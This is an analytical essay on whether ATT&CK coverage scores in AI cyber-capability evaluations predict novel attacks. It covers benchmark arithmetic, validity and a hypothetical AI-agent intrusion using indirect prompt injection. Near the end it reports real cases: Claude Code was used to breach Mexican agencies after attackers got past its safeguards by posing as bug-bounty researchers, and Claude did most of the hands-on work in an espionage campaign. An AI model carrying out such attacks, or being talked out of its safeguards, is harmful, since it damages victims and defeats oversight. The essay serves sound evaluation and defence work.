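# Does coverage of MITRE ATT&amp;CK techniques predict novel cyberattack methods by AI?

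## What MITRE ATT&amp;CK records and what a coverage score counts

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary, so a company investigating a break-in and a government agency warning others about it can use the same name and number for the same behaviour.

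People who test AI models for hacking ability have adopted that vocabulary. They label each test with the catalogue entries it involves, and some then report how much of the catalogue their tests, or the model, covered. Whether that figure predicts what the model could do in a real attack, including one unlike any on record, depends first on what MITRE puts into the catalogue and what the testers count. An attack could be unlike any on record because it uses a new method, adapts to defences the model has never met, or runs at a speed and scale no human team reaches.

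### How MITRE organises the catalogue

ATT&CK began as an aid to defenders. In 2010 MITRE let its researchers experiment on a working section of its corporate network. One team imitated known hacking groups, another tried to detect them, and both needed a list of what such groups do. The main measure of success was how well the defenders detected already documented behaviour, according to the project's design document, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020). MITRE drew up the first version in 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It has since added Mac and Linux computers, mobile phones, cloud services and industrial control systems.

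Suppose an attacker has gained control of an office computer and runs ipconfig, a standard Windows command that displays the machine's network settings. The attacker's aim, learning about the surroundings, is the tactic, which MITRE calls Discovery. The method, looking up how the machine connects to the network, is the technique, which MITRE calls System Network Configuration Discovery. Running ipconfig is the procedure, the particular way this attacker carried out the technique. An attacker who used another Windows tool to get the same details would be following a different procedure under the same technique.

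Many techniques have more specific forms called sub-techniques. Hidden Files and Directories, for instance, is a sub-technique of Hide Artifacts. MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had grown very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour, and because it wanted to reduce the number of techniques to a manageable level. A technique's number is a T followed by four digits, to which a sub-technique's number adds a point and three more digits. Procedures appear as examples on an entry's page and do not count towards MITRE's totals. Strom and colleagues concede that nobody can know all the procedures for a technique in advance.

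Strom and colleagues deliberately wrote the entries at a middle level of detail. General models of an intrusion divide it into a few broad stages, which are too coarse for a defender who has to decide what to monitor, while databases of software flaws list individual bugs but contain little information about how an attacker would use them. For example, Strom and colleagues considered a separate entry for SQL injection, a common way of slipping commands to a database through a badly secured web page. They decided to treat it as a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because its variants did not call for fundamentally different detection or defence.

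MITRE released the current version of ATT&CK, version 20, on 13 October 2026. Its section on enterprise systems, meaning ordinary office networks, servers and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate sections. In this release, MITRE also added techniques that involve AI.

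### What earns an entry

ATT&CK's entries are based on techniques that attackers have been observed using. Strom and colleagues say that most of the material comes from public incident reports, chiefly of intrusions by persistent, well-organised groups, and that this keeps the catalogue close to the threats a defender is likely to meet. They wanted to exclude theoretical techniques that are too difficult or not useful enough for anyone to bother with.

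The rule is flexible. The vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so MITRE also considers evidence from private sources, provided that public sources show the technique exists, and circumstantial signs that attackers are using a technique nobody reports. It also makes an exception for new methods published by red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack them as a test, because real attackers have been quick to borrow from such work. MITRE can list one of these methods before any real attacker is known to have used it, if its curators judge it useful and likely to spread.

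So not every entry is something an attacker has already done. But even under the exception, someone has to invent and publish a method before MITRE can record it.

### How testers label an AI test

AI developers already use ATT&CK when they plan their tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, lists it in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) among the tools that firms use to work out how an attacker might exploit a model and, from that, which abilities to test.

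The simplest tests are quizzes. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, where the model may have to work through several machines. Both usually rely on scaffolding, the code and tools that let a model take many steps on its own. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have no common standard for scaffolding, which makes their results hard to compare, and that many ranges have no defenders.

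Labelling a task means deciding which catalogue entries it involves. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of AI models in penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), gives some sample labels. For example, it places network scans under the tactic Reconnaissance, with the entries T1595.002 (which it calls Active Scanning) and T1592 (Gather Victim Host Information). The first label is slightly wrong, because the digits after the point mark a sub-technique but Active Scanning is the name of the parent technique. The slip is trivial in a list of examples, but it matters more to anyone who later adds up the labels and needs to know whether they are counting techniques or sub-techniques.

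MITRE has built its own framework for testing large language models (LLMs), called Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing, or OCCULT (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to give security experts a repeatable way to measure the plausible risk from a particular model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (August 2025), Dotter explained that her team built it because models trained for hacking were appearing, and most existing tests were one-off exercises or looked at a single skill. The team wanted tests it could tie to known attacker behaviour, so it used ATT&CK.

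OCCULT classifies each test by its area of activity, the model's role and the kind of reasoning required, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. The areas of activity follow the catalogue's tactics. The model's role ranges from advising a human attacker to operating alone, and the reasoning includes planning and adjusting after a failed step. One of the framework's benchmarks is a multiple-choice test whose 30 questions cover 44 of the catalogue's techniques, so a single question often carries more than one label. Another puts the model into CyberLayer, a simulation in which it types commands as if at a real terminal while researchers watch which tools it picks and how much evidence it leaves behind.

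In results they called preliminary, Kouremetis and colleagues reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% on the multiple-choice tests. From the tests and simulations, they concluded that the risk of people using AI to scale up realistic attacks had grown significantly. They set out to study tactics that attackers use today, and the summary of their findings includes no forecast about methods outside the catalogue. They were also wary of the multiple-choice format, and SC Media quoted them as saying that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient", because an operation also requires understanding an unfamiliar environment and deciding what to do in it.

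Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to advise defenders on where to spend money. They argued that a company cannot learn which defence to strengthen from a high score on a hacking puzzle, and that the main danger was AI making the expensive parts of an attack cheap. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's wider data on incidents, to identify seven typical attack chains. An attack chain is the sequence of stages from scouting a target to stealing or destroying something. The seven include phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

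They then used records of past breaches and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. For these stages they chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges from a private library, so that the model could not have seen the answers during training. They allowed Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 commands per challenge. Its score, now out of date, was 11 out of 50, including 1 of the 12 hardest.

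Rodriguez and colleagues listed the attack methods in their challenges in a table of 32 items, from Active Scanning to encrypting stolen data before sending it out. Some items are catalogue techniques under their official names. Others, such as "Weak Randomness", describe a kind of software flaw, and one is SQL injection, which MITRE had declined to list separately. Because the list mixes these kinds of item, dividing 32 by the size of the catalogue would not give a meaningful percentage, and the researchers did not calculate one. They described the items as representative and said they were aiming for breadth across the stages of an attack. They planned to revise the attack chains as new evidence came in. They concluded that the model could make attackers faster and let them operate at greater scale, but that it lacked the skill to give them breakthrough capabilities.

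### What the percentage counts

Where someone does report a percentage, the arithmetic is simple:

coverage = entries covered ÷ entries listed

The word "covered" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to AI. A defender might say that a technique is covered when the company logs its use, when its use triggers an alarm, or when a practice attack has shown that the alarm works. Strom and colleagues list questions of this sort without settling them. They add that ATT&CK "is not intended to provide a checklist", that covering all of it is unrealistic, and that anyone who maps their work to it should be able to explain which procedures they mean.

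When applied to AI, coverage can mean the share of ATT&CK entries that a test suite includes, which stays the same even if the model fails every test. It can also mean the share that a model has performed successfully under test conditions, which can be close to zero even when the suite includes most entries. Quizzes make this share harder to measure, because a correct answer about a technique is evidence that the model knows of it, but much weaker evidence that the model could carry it out. A third meaning is the share that investigators have seen in real misuse of AI, which depends on what people have attempted and what the investigators noticed.

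The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 222 techniques for enterprise systems in version 19 of the catalogue. A hypothetical suite whose tests involve 60 of them would have a coverage of 60 ÷ 222, or 27.0%. In October the list grew to 227. If all 60 techniques carry over and the suite tests none of the new ones, its coverage falls to 60 ÷ 227, or 26.4%, even though the model and the tests are the same. Coverage can also rise this way, because MITRE sometimes merges techniques.

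Changing the level at which coverage is counted affects the score much more. The same 60 entries make up 8.5% of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20. If they include at least one from every tactic, the suite's owner could just as correctly report that it covers all 15 tactics, or 100%.

Testers may also have good reasons for shortening the list. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) compares the techniques that MITRE attributes to known hacking groups with those that appeared when researchers ran attacks based on the same groups in a cyber range. It leaves out techniques for phones, industrial equipment, cloud services and Macs because the range had none of these. The total therefore depends on what the range contains. If a range could support only 120 of the 227 techniques, the invented suite's 60 would be 50% of the techniques possible there. A reader who saw only the percentage could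 not tell whether it meant half of those 120 or half of the full catalogue.

The top of the fraction hides as much as the bottom. In most schemes an entry is either covered or not, and one success earns the same credit as a hundred. *Synthetic APTs* marks a technique as observed if it turned up in any of the experiments with a given group's profile. *CRAKEN* (2025), which presents an AI hacking agent, has the more informative habit of printing the number of challenges solved under each label. The models it used are long out of date, but the counts show what a tick conceals:

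| Technique | Challenges with this label | Solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Solved with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for Client Execution | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| Hijack Execution Flow | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Unsecured Credentials | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Brute Force | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Weaken Encryption | 9 | 1 | 0 |

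If solving one challenge is enough to count a technique as covered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers all seven of these techniques (100%) and GPT-4o covers five (71%). Their success rates are much lower. Adding up the rows, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 23 times out of 128 (18%) and GPT-4o succeeded 8 times out of 128 (6%), though the rows may overlap because a challenge can carry several labels. The coverage score leaves out how often a model succeeded, so in the first row six successes count the same as one.

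Coverage also depends on the scaffolding around the model. *CRAKEN* reports results for three agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 17 challenges under Exploit Public-Facing Application, the model solved three in CRAKEN, one in D-CIPHER and none in EnIGMA. By the one-success rule, the technique would count as covered in CRAKEN and D-CIPHER but not in EnIGMA.

Counts from real misuse raise a different difficulty because no evaluator set the tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that it had matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK. A technique missing from such a record might be one the model cannot perform, one no attacker needed, or one the company failed to spot.

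## The argument that a record of past attacks cannot predict new ones

A coverage score concerns attack methods that people already know about. Someone worried about new kinds of attack might dismiss it on these grounds:

1. ATT&CK lists only what people have seen attackers do.
2. The most worrying AI capabilities would lead to attacks that nobody has seen.
3. ATT&CK therefore does not list those capabilities.
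4. Coverage of ATT&CK therefore cannot reveal whether a model has them.

The claim about what ATT&CK lists is nearly true, the main exception being methods that red teams publish.

AI developers' policies support the claim about worrying capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of hacking ability at which companies say a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all refer to new attack strategies in their definitions of these levels. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, includes a model that can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

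Jackson and colleagues think the companies pay too much attention to novelty. They argue that AI could shift the balance between attackers and defenders by improving ordinary methods, long before it invents new ones. That is a good reason not to treat novelty as the only danger, but it leaves open whether coverage helps predict new attacks. OpenAI is also concerned with more than new methods. Its next level down, High, includes a model that automates a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Such an operation might use only techniques listed in ATT&CK, which has no entry for carrying them all out without a person.

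### Where the argument goes wrong

If ATT&CK lists only attacks people have seen, and the worrying ones are unseen, then ATT&CK does not list the worrying ones. But it does not follow that coverage can reveal nothing about them. That conclusion depends on the false assumption that a test is informative only about the behaviour it includes. A mathematics exam, for example, contains none of the problems a student will meet the following year, yet the result is a fair guide to how the student will do.

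Machine learning depends on using past cases to predict new ones, so it conflicts with the argument that a record of past attacks cannot do this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes inferring performance on unseen cases from test scores as "arguably the standard form of inference in machine learning". But this inference has conditions, and in the standard case the unseen cases are a random sample from the same source as the tested ones.

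Results on old tasks can predict results on new ones very well when the tasks are similar. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares the rankings of 25 leaderboard entries on public tasks and on tasks the leaderboard's makers held back. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, about 94 of every 100 pairs of entries are in the same order in both rankings.

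Results are less encouraging when the new cases come from a different domain. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) concludes that predicting how computer vision methods will rank in a new domain is "far from being an easy or solved problem". An attack that nobody has thought of is more like a case from a new domain than a held-back task, and no tester can draw a random sample of attacks that do not exist yet. So coverage might predict new attacks, but that claim needs evidence.

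### Three meanings of "predict"

The evidence needed depends on what "predict" means. If it means that the list contains the new behaviour, the argument above holds, at least for the part of an attack that is new. Many of the other steps may be familiar, since an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw may still have to find passwords and move between machines.

"Predict" could also mean that models with higher coverage scores tend to be better at inventing new attacks. Researchers call this criterion validity, and a list can have it even if it contains no new behaviours.

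In the most demanding sense of "predict", coverage must add information beyond a model's general ability, which researchers call incremental validity. Among schoolchildren, shoe size rises with reading ability because both rise with age, so a teacher who already knows a child's age can't predict the child's reading any better by knowing their shoe size. Similarly, coverage could be higher in models that are better at everything, and add nothing for someone who already knows each model's general ability.

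*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and says that few if any have been properly tested to see whether they measure what their makers claim.

### Could one skill drive both old and new attacks?

The best reason to expect coverage to predict a model's ability to carry out novel attacks is that known and novel methods may require the same skills. An attacker needs to read unfamiliar code, plan several steps ahead and notice when something has failed, whether or not the method is in ATT&CK. A model that carries out many known techniques has probably shown some of these skills.

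There is good evidence that a common skill underlies AI models' performance on different tasks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks, ranging from science questions to work that people do for pay. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated. Zhu then predicted scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a more elaborate summary explained 81%. The predictors included the other three work-related benchmarks, which made prediction easier, and no benchmark involved novel attacks. Still, the pattern is strong enough that it probably applies to hacking at least partly.

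If a plain average of unrelated tests already separates strong models from weak ones, as the same result suggests, a coverage score must improve on that average to be worth collecting as a predictor of novel attacks. Release date also accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor, so coverage and the ability to devise novel attacks could rise together from older to newer models simply because newer models do better at both.

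Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested directly whether benchmark scores add information about performance on related tasks, though in language rather than hacking. They gave 23 openly available models four well-known tests of common sense and eight other tasks that seem to need it, such as keeping track of a story character's false beliefs. One of the common-sense tests, WinoGrande, ranked the models much as the false-belief task did, with a correlation of 0.88. But four of the eight tasks had no reliable positive correlation with any of the common-sense tests. No correlation remained statistically significant after they controlled for each model's size, family and scores on unrelated benchmarks.

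With only 23 models, Gevers and Daelemans could have missed a real effect. They also predicted the results of a model family from those of the other five, and in that check the common-sense scores clearly improved the forecasts for two tasks. They tentatively suggest that these two tasks were the most similar to the original tests. If hacking works the same way, ATT&CK coverage will be a decent guide to attacks that resemble catalogued techniques but a poor guide to the novel attacks at issue here.

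Even if tests measure a real common skill, their scores stop being useful once every strong model reaches the top of the scale. *CyberCertBench* (2026) notes that leading models achieve near-perfect scores on many cybersecurity benchmarks, so these benchmarks can no longer separate them. DeepSeek-R1's results on the OCCULT quizzes were an early example.

Counting a technique as covered after a single success brings the ceiling closer. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and its testers allow *n* independent attempts, the chance that the technique ends up covered is

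1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose testers allow ten attempts at each technique. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts can expect 89% coverage, and one that succeeds on 90% can expect almost 100%. A 70-point difference in success rate becomes an 11-point difference in coverage. An even better model could not score noticeably higher, so coverage may stay flat while the skill that would produce new attacks keeps growing.

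### Do attackers ever change?

Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary defends the catalogue on quite different grounds, arguing that attackers hardly change. In the abstract of his October 2025 talk at MITRE's ATT&CK conference, which appears in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, he says that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, that new names and technologies create an illusion of change, and that "the past is indeed a good predictor of the future".

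Validato (2025), a security-testing company that wrote up Red Canary's presentation, lists the top 10, 20 and 30 of these "forever techniques". The first ten include stealing stored passwords, running commands through PowerShell (a Windows tool for administrators) and hiding code inside another program. The advice to defenders was to start with these rather than pursue coverage of the full catalogue, which makes Donohue's view hard to use in defence of a coverage percentage. Ten entries are 1.4% of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20, so covering the ones he considers most important would barely raise a score that weights all entries equally.

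Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) found that, over five years, 46% of the company's detections involved at least one of the ten most common techniques, and 63% involved at least one of the top twenty. Those shares are high for so few techniques, but 54% of detections involved none of the top ten and 37% involved none of the top twenty, although some of these may have had no ATT&CK label at all.

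The ranking is also somewhat circular, because Red Canary finds threats with detection rules, many of them written for particular techniques, and a method without a rule is less likely to enter the ranking. The company says that when an unexpected technique appears near the top, it is almost always because Red Canary has begun monitoring a new kind of technology. For example, attacks on login accounts rose from 20% of its detections in 2024 to 53% in 2025, partly because more customers had bought products that monitor those accounts.

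Part of the stability comes from how broad the labels are. Splunk's *Macro-ATT&CK 2024*, which uses data from 2020 to 2024, finds that a few techniques dominate their tactics and describes these as "exceptionally broad categories". A broad label can stay at the top while the behaviour under it changes. Donohue's colleague Stef Rand gave an example at the same conference. In March 2024 researchers first reported a trick in which a web page persuades people to copy a malicious command and run it themselves. A year later MITRE added it as a sub-technique, and it has its own entry among the top techniques in Red Canary's 2026 report. Donohue could fairly reply that it belongs under User Execution, the long-established technique of fooling someone into running something harmful, but a defender who had prepared only for the older forms would still have had a new problem.

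Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Donohue, even where attackers use AI. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks by AI agents, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, found that attackers had used AI throughout 2025 to speed up techniques they already had. Both findings describe what attackers chose to do, often with cheap models, and a model may be capable of things that nobody has needed from it yet.

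People's habits also reflect their costs. Suppose a known method costs $1,000 per attempt and works one time in ten, so 20 break-ins cost $200,000. A new method would cost the same per attempt and work half the time, but developing it would cost $200,000, so 20 break-ins would cost $240,000. A sensible attacker sticks with the old method. If AI reduces the development cost to $20,000, the total for the new method falls to $60,000 and the attacker should switch. These figures are invented, but they show how attackers could repeat the same methods for years and then stop without any change in their aims.

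Cheaper AI will not necessarily push attackers toward new methods. If it also cuts the cost of each attempt to $100, the known method costs $20,000 and the new one $24,000, so attackers again save money by using the known method. This may be what the NCSC is seeing. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger came from long-tolerated flaws that attackers can now find and exploit at enormous scale, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He added that AI was also helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever. As defenders fix old flaws, known methods will succeed less often and attackers will have more reason to look for new ones. Donohue's data cannot show how long that will take, because they come from a period when developing new methods was expensive.

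### Low scores and high scores

A low coverage score can be better evidence than a high one about whether a model could carry out new attacks. Most new attacks would probably still depend on many ordinary steps, so a model that cannot manage those steps is unlikely to complete one, but managing them does not show that a model can invent an attack.

How much either result should change a reader's mind depends on how many models would pass in each case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in five can invent a new attack method, and that a model "passes" if its coverage reaches some fixed level. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities that a particular model is one of the inventive ones:

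| Test conditions | Inventive models that pass | Other models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding test, good set-up | 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| Easy test, most models near the top | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Demanding test, but half the models that should pass do not | 47.5% | 15% | 44% | 13% |

Before the test, the probability that the model is inventive was 20%. Failing the demanding test brings it close to zero, while passing raises it to just under 50%. Passing the easy test barely changes it, and coverage is becoming an easy test as models improve. In the last row, a fault in the testing causes failures in half of the models that should pass. The probability after a failure is then 13%, more than six times as high as on the same test when it is set up properly.

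Such faults are common. *From Capabilities to Performance* found that its models, now long out of date, did significantly better on complicated attacks after the researchers added memory, planning and other aids. Testing only the plain versions would have underestimated them. Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that refuses to attack a practice machine gets the same zero as one that cannot. Jackson and colleagues note that evaluations establish only a lower limit on ability and often underestimate what determined attackers can achieve by combining a model with their existing tools.

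Events have already cast doubt on one conclusion drawn from low benchmark scores. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested seven leading models in October 2025 and found that none could get past the benchmark's defences. They concluded that current models did not yet pose a general threat in cyberattacks. The month before, Anthropic had detected a spying campaign in which, by its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers had divided the operation into small technical tasks and written careful prompts for each. People still supervised the campaign, and it is not evidence of new attack methods, but a reader of the benchmark alone would not have expected a model to do so much of the work.

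Low coverage can also be accurate but misleading if a model has one narrow but deep skill. For example, a model might be very good at finding unknown flaws in web browsers and very poor at nearly everything else. It might manage only 12 of the 227 enterprise techniques, or 5.3%, but an attacker who already knew how to carry out the rest of the attack would need only the browser flaw.

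## Deciding what counts as a new attack method

An attack can be new in only one respect, as when an intruder gets in through a previously unknown flaw and then does everything else in the usual way. An evaluator has to decide what was new about such an attack before asking whether coverage predicted it.

An attack method counts as new on a given date if it did not yet appear in ATT&CK, databases of software flaws, incident reports or published research. Checking ATT&CK alone is not enough, because MITRE deliberately leaves out individual software flaws and usually adds a method only after someone has reported it.

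### Five questions about an attack

1. **Flaw:** Did the attacker exploit a weakness nobody had reported, but in a familiar way?
2. **Procedure:** Did the attacker carry out a known technique in a way nobody had reported?
3. **Combination:** Did the attacker put known techniques together in an unreported way to achieve something?
4. **Technique:** Did the attacker do anything that fits no known technique, in ATT&CK or elsewhere?
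5. **Tempo or scale:** Did the attacker work faster, hit more targets or need fewer people than in any recorded attack of the kind?

More than one answer can be yes, so the evaluator should always ask all five questions. The questions are not ordered by skill or danger. Finding a flaw can take more ingenuity than inventing a technique, as when one of Anthropic's models found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, in July 2026.

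### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose that in June 2026 an attacker uses an AI agent to attack a freight company. The agent breaks into the company's customer portal through a zero-day flaw. It hides its program by scattering the pieces among thousands of shipment records, a hiding place that no report has described. It then finds the password to an account used for printing and uses the account to redirect the nightly payroll backup to the portal, where it can read the files. Attackers often misuse accounts and gather files in one place, but nobody has recorded the two combined in this way.

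The agent then plants instructions in a document that the company's own AI assistant will read, and the assistant sends the payroll files out. Over the same weekend the agent does all this to 40 freight companies that use the same portal.

| What the agent did | What might be new | ATT&CK label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the portal | Flaw | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | That nobody knew of the flaw |
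| Hid its program in shipment records | Procedure | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | The hiding place |
| Used the printing account to redirect the backup | Combination | Valid Accounts (T1078) and Data Staged (T1074) | That the second step depended on the first |
| Planted instructions for the AI assistant | Technique | None of its own in version 19; Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) in version 20 | In version 19, the method itself |
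| Repeated the attack at 40 companies in a weekend | Tempo or scale | The same labels for each company | The time taken, the number of victims and how little people had to do |

The label in the first row would be the same if the portal's maker had fixed the flaw years ago and the company had never installed the fix. Whether the flaw is old or a zero-day matters a lot when judging a model, because the model may only have to follow a published description to use an old flaw, but it has to find a zero-day itself unless someone has given it one.

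MITRE sometimes keeps this information elsewhere. *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE, shows MITRE's page on a wave of attacks in July 2025 against SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The page gives the official number of each flaw and explains that the first fixes were incomplete. But a coverage score counts technique labels, which are the same for every flaw in a public-facing server.

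So an attack can be new even when an evaluator can find a label for every step. Every step in the freight attack has a label under version 20. Anthropic found a label for all 13,873 of its observations of misuse but still called for new categories.

New procedures are harder to spot than new flaws because they have no numbered database entries. MITRE sometimes gives one its own ATT&CK entry. In 2025, security companies described attackers hiding malicious code in text characters that take up space in a file but do not appear on the screen. An analyst at the time would probably have used the broad label for obfuscation. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows a separate entry for this method in version 19.

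Defenders have the same trouble with their own coverage scores. In a case study listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, researchers looked at the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. They found that a company can score high on technique coverage even if its alarms would miss some ways of carrying out those techniques.

A new tool does not always mean a new procedure. In December 2025, attackers used two previously undocumented data-destroying programs against Polish energy companies. Destroying data is an old technique, and the attackers spread the programs through Group Policy, the standard Windows system for managing many computers. An evaluator would need to know how the programs worked before deciding that anything besides the software was new.

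Combinations of techniques are the hardest to check. Choosing four different techniques from the 227 in version 20 of ATT&CK and putting them in order gives about 2.6 billion sequences. Most would make no sense as an attack, but no catalogue could list all those that would. A model could reach 100% coverage by performing every technique separately, even if nobody had tested it on more than a handful of sequences.

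People disagree about whether a change in speed makes an attack method new. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research from around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using AI agent frameworks built for penetration testing. These findings are compatible because an attack can be old on the first four questions and new on the fifth.

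### When there is no label

In June 2026, an evaluator working through the freight attack would have found no separate entry in version 19 for the instructions planted in the document, and could easily have reported a wholly new technique.

That would have been wrong by more than two years. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) had already described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. The system may then follow them, because such applications don't clearly separate data from instructions. The method also appears in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, under the title *Indirect*. Someone who checked only the enterprise section of ATT&CK would have missed both the paper and the ATLAS entry.

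A missing label is therefore a reason to search further. Even a thorough search can't prove that nobody has used a method before, because many incidents never become public. The evaluator can only report that they found no earlier case, along with where they looked and up to what date.

### What MITRE added for AI in 2026

MITRE released version 19 on 28 April. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) picks out three new techniques that reflect attackers' use of AI:

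- Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers asking a chatbot or similar service for help in choosing and researching targets.
- Generate Content (T1683) covers making material to deceive people. It has one sub-technique for written content and another for audio and video.
- Social Engineering (T1684) covers manipulating people through any channel, including phone calls with AI-generated voices.

Only the first is specifically about AI. A fraudulent email gets the same Generate Content label whether the attacker writes it by hand, pays somebody to write it or has a model produce it, so counts of the label don't measure how often attackers use AI for this.

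The behaviour was not new in April either. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) lists two hacking groups that have used language models this way, APT42 from Iran and Kimsuky from North Korea. One of the page's two sources is a Microsoft report from 14 February 2024. According to the citation, MITRE retrieved that report on 11 March 2024, about two years before it created the entry on 25 March 2026.

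In version 20, released in October, MITRE added techniques for attacks on AI systems. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees) marks Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) as new. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) also lists the removal of data by AI agents among the additions.

The additions cover using AI to prepare an attack and turning a victim's AI against its owner. The agent in the freight attack also ran the whole operation, which none of these entries describes.

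### Old behaviour under new numbers

The list of techniques added in version 19 is a poor guide to what attackers had recently begun to do, because much of it comes from a reorganisation.

Until April, the tactic Defense Evasion covered everything attackers did to avoid being caught. MITRE then split it into Stealth, which covers trying to blend in while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment, which covers interfering with the tools, for example by switching them off or deleting their logs. Some techniques belong to both.

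The split also changed the numbering. MITRE withdrew Impair Defenses (T1562) and merged it, along with two of its sub-techniques, into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). It gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. In the changelog, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense therefore lists switching off the Windows event log as an added technique, even though the entry cites a 2021 page with the old number, T1562.002, in its title.

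D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) points out that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28," the day v19 was released. Defenders still had to relabel the affected detection rules to keep their coverage figures accurate, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains to customers how to find and update them.

A test suite's score can change for the same reason. Suppose a suite had at least one test for each of the 14 tactics that existed before the split, and its only test of Defense Evasion involved hiding a file. It would have covered 100% of the tactics in March but 14 of 15, or 93%, in May, because it had no test for Defense Impairment.

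Before treating an added entry as new behaviour, an evaluator should check MITRE's table matching old numbers to new ones, which shows which entries were renumbered. The table doesn't help with entries like Query Public AI Services, which has no predecessor but describes something attackers were doing by early 2024. For those, the evaluator has to check the dates of the reports cited in the entry.

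### The breach of Mexican government systems

Version 20 also adds a campaign entry, a page about a single operation, on what MITRE calls "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one or more attackers got into nine government agencies with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The security company Gambit Security investigated, but accounts of its findings differ on how many people were involved. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group, and VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* refers to a single attacker.

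The AI tools helped with scouting, running commands, working on exploits and analysing the stolen data. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* reports that the attackers sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts and got past its safeguards by posing as researchers in a bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that about 75% of the remote command activity came through AI-assisted workflows. The operation also involved manual work, but the automation greatly shortened the time between getting in and taking full control.

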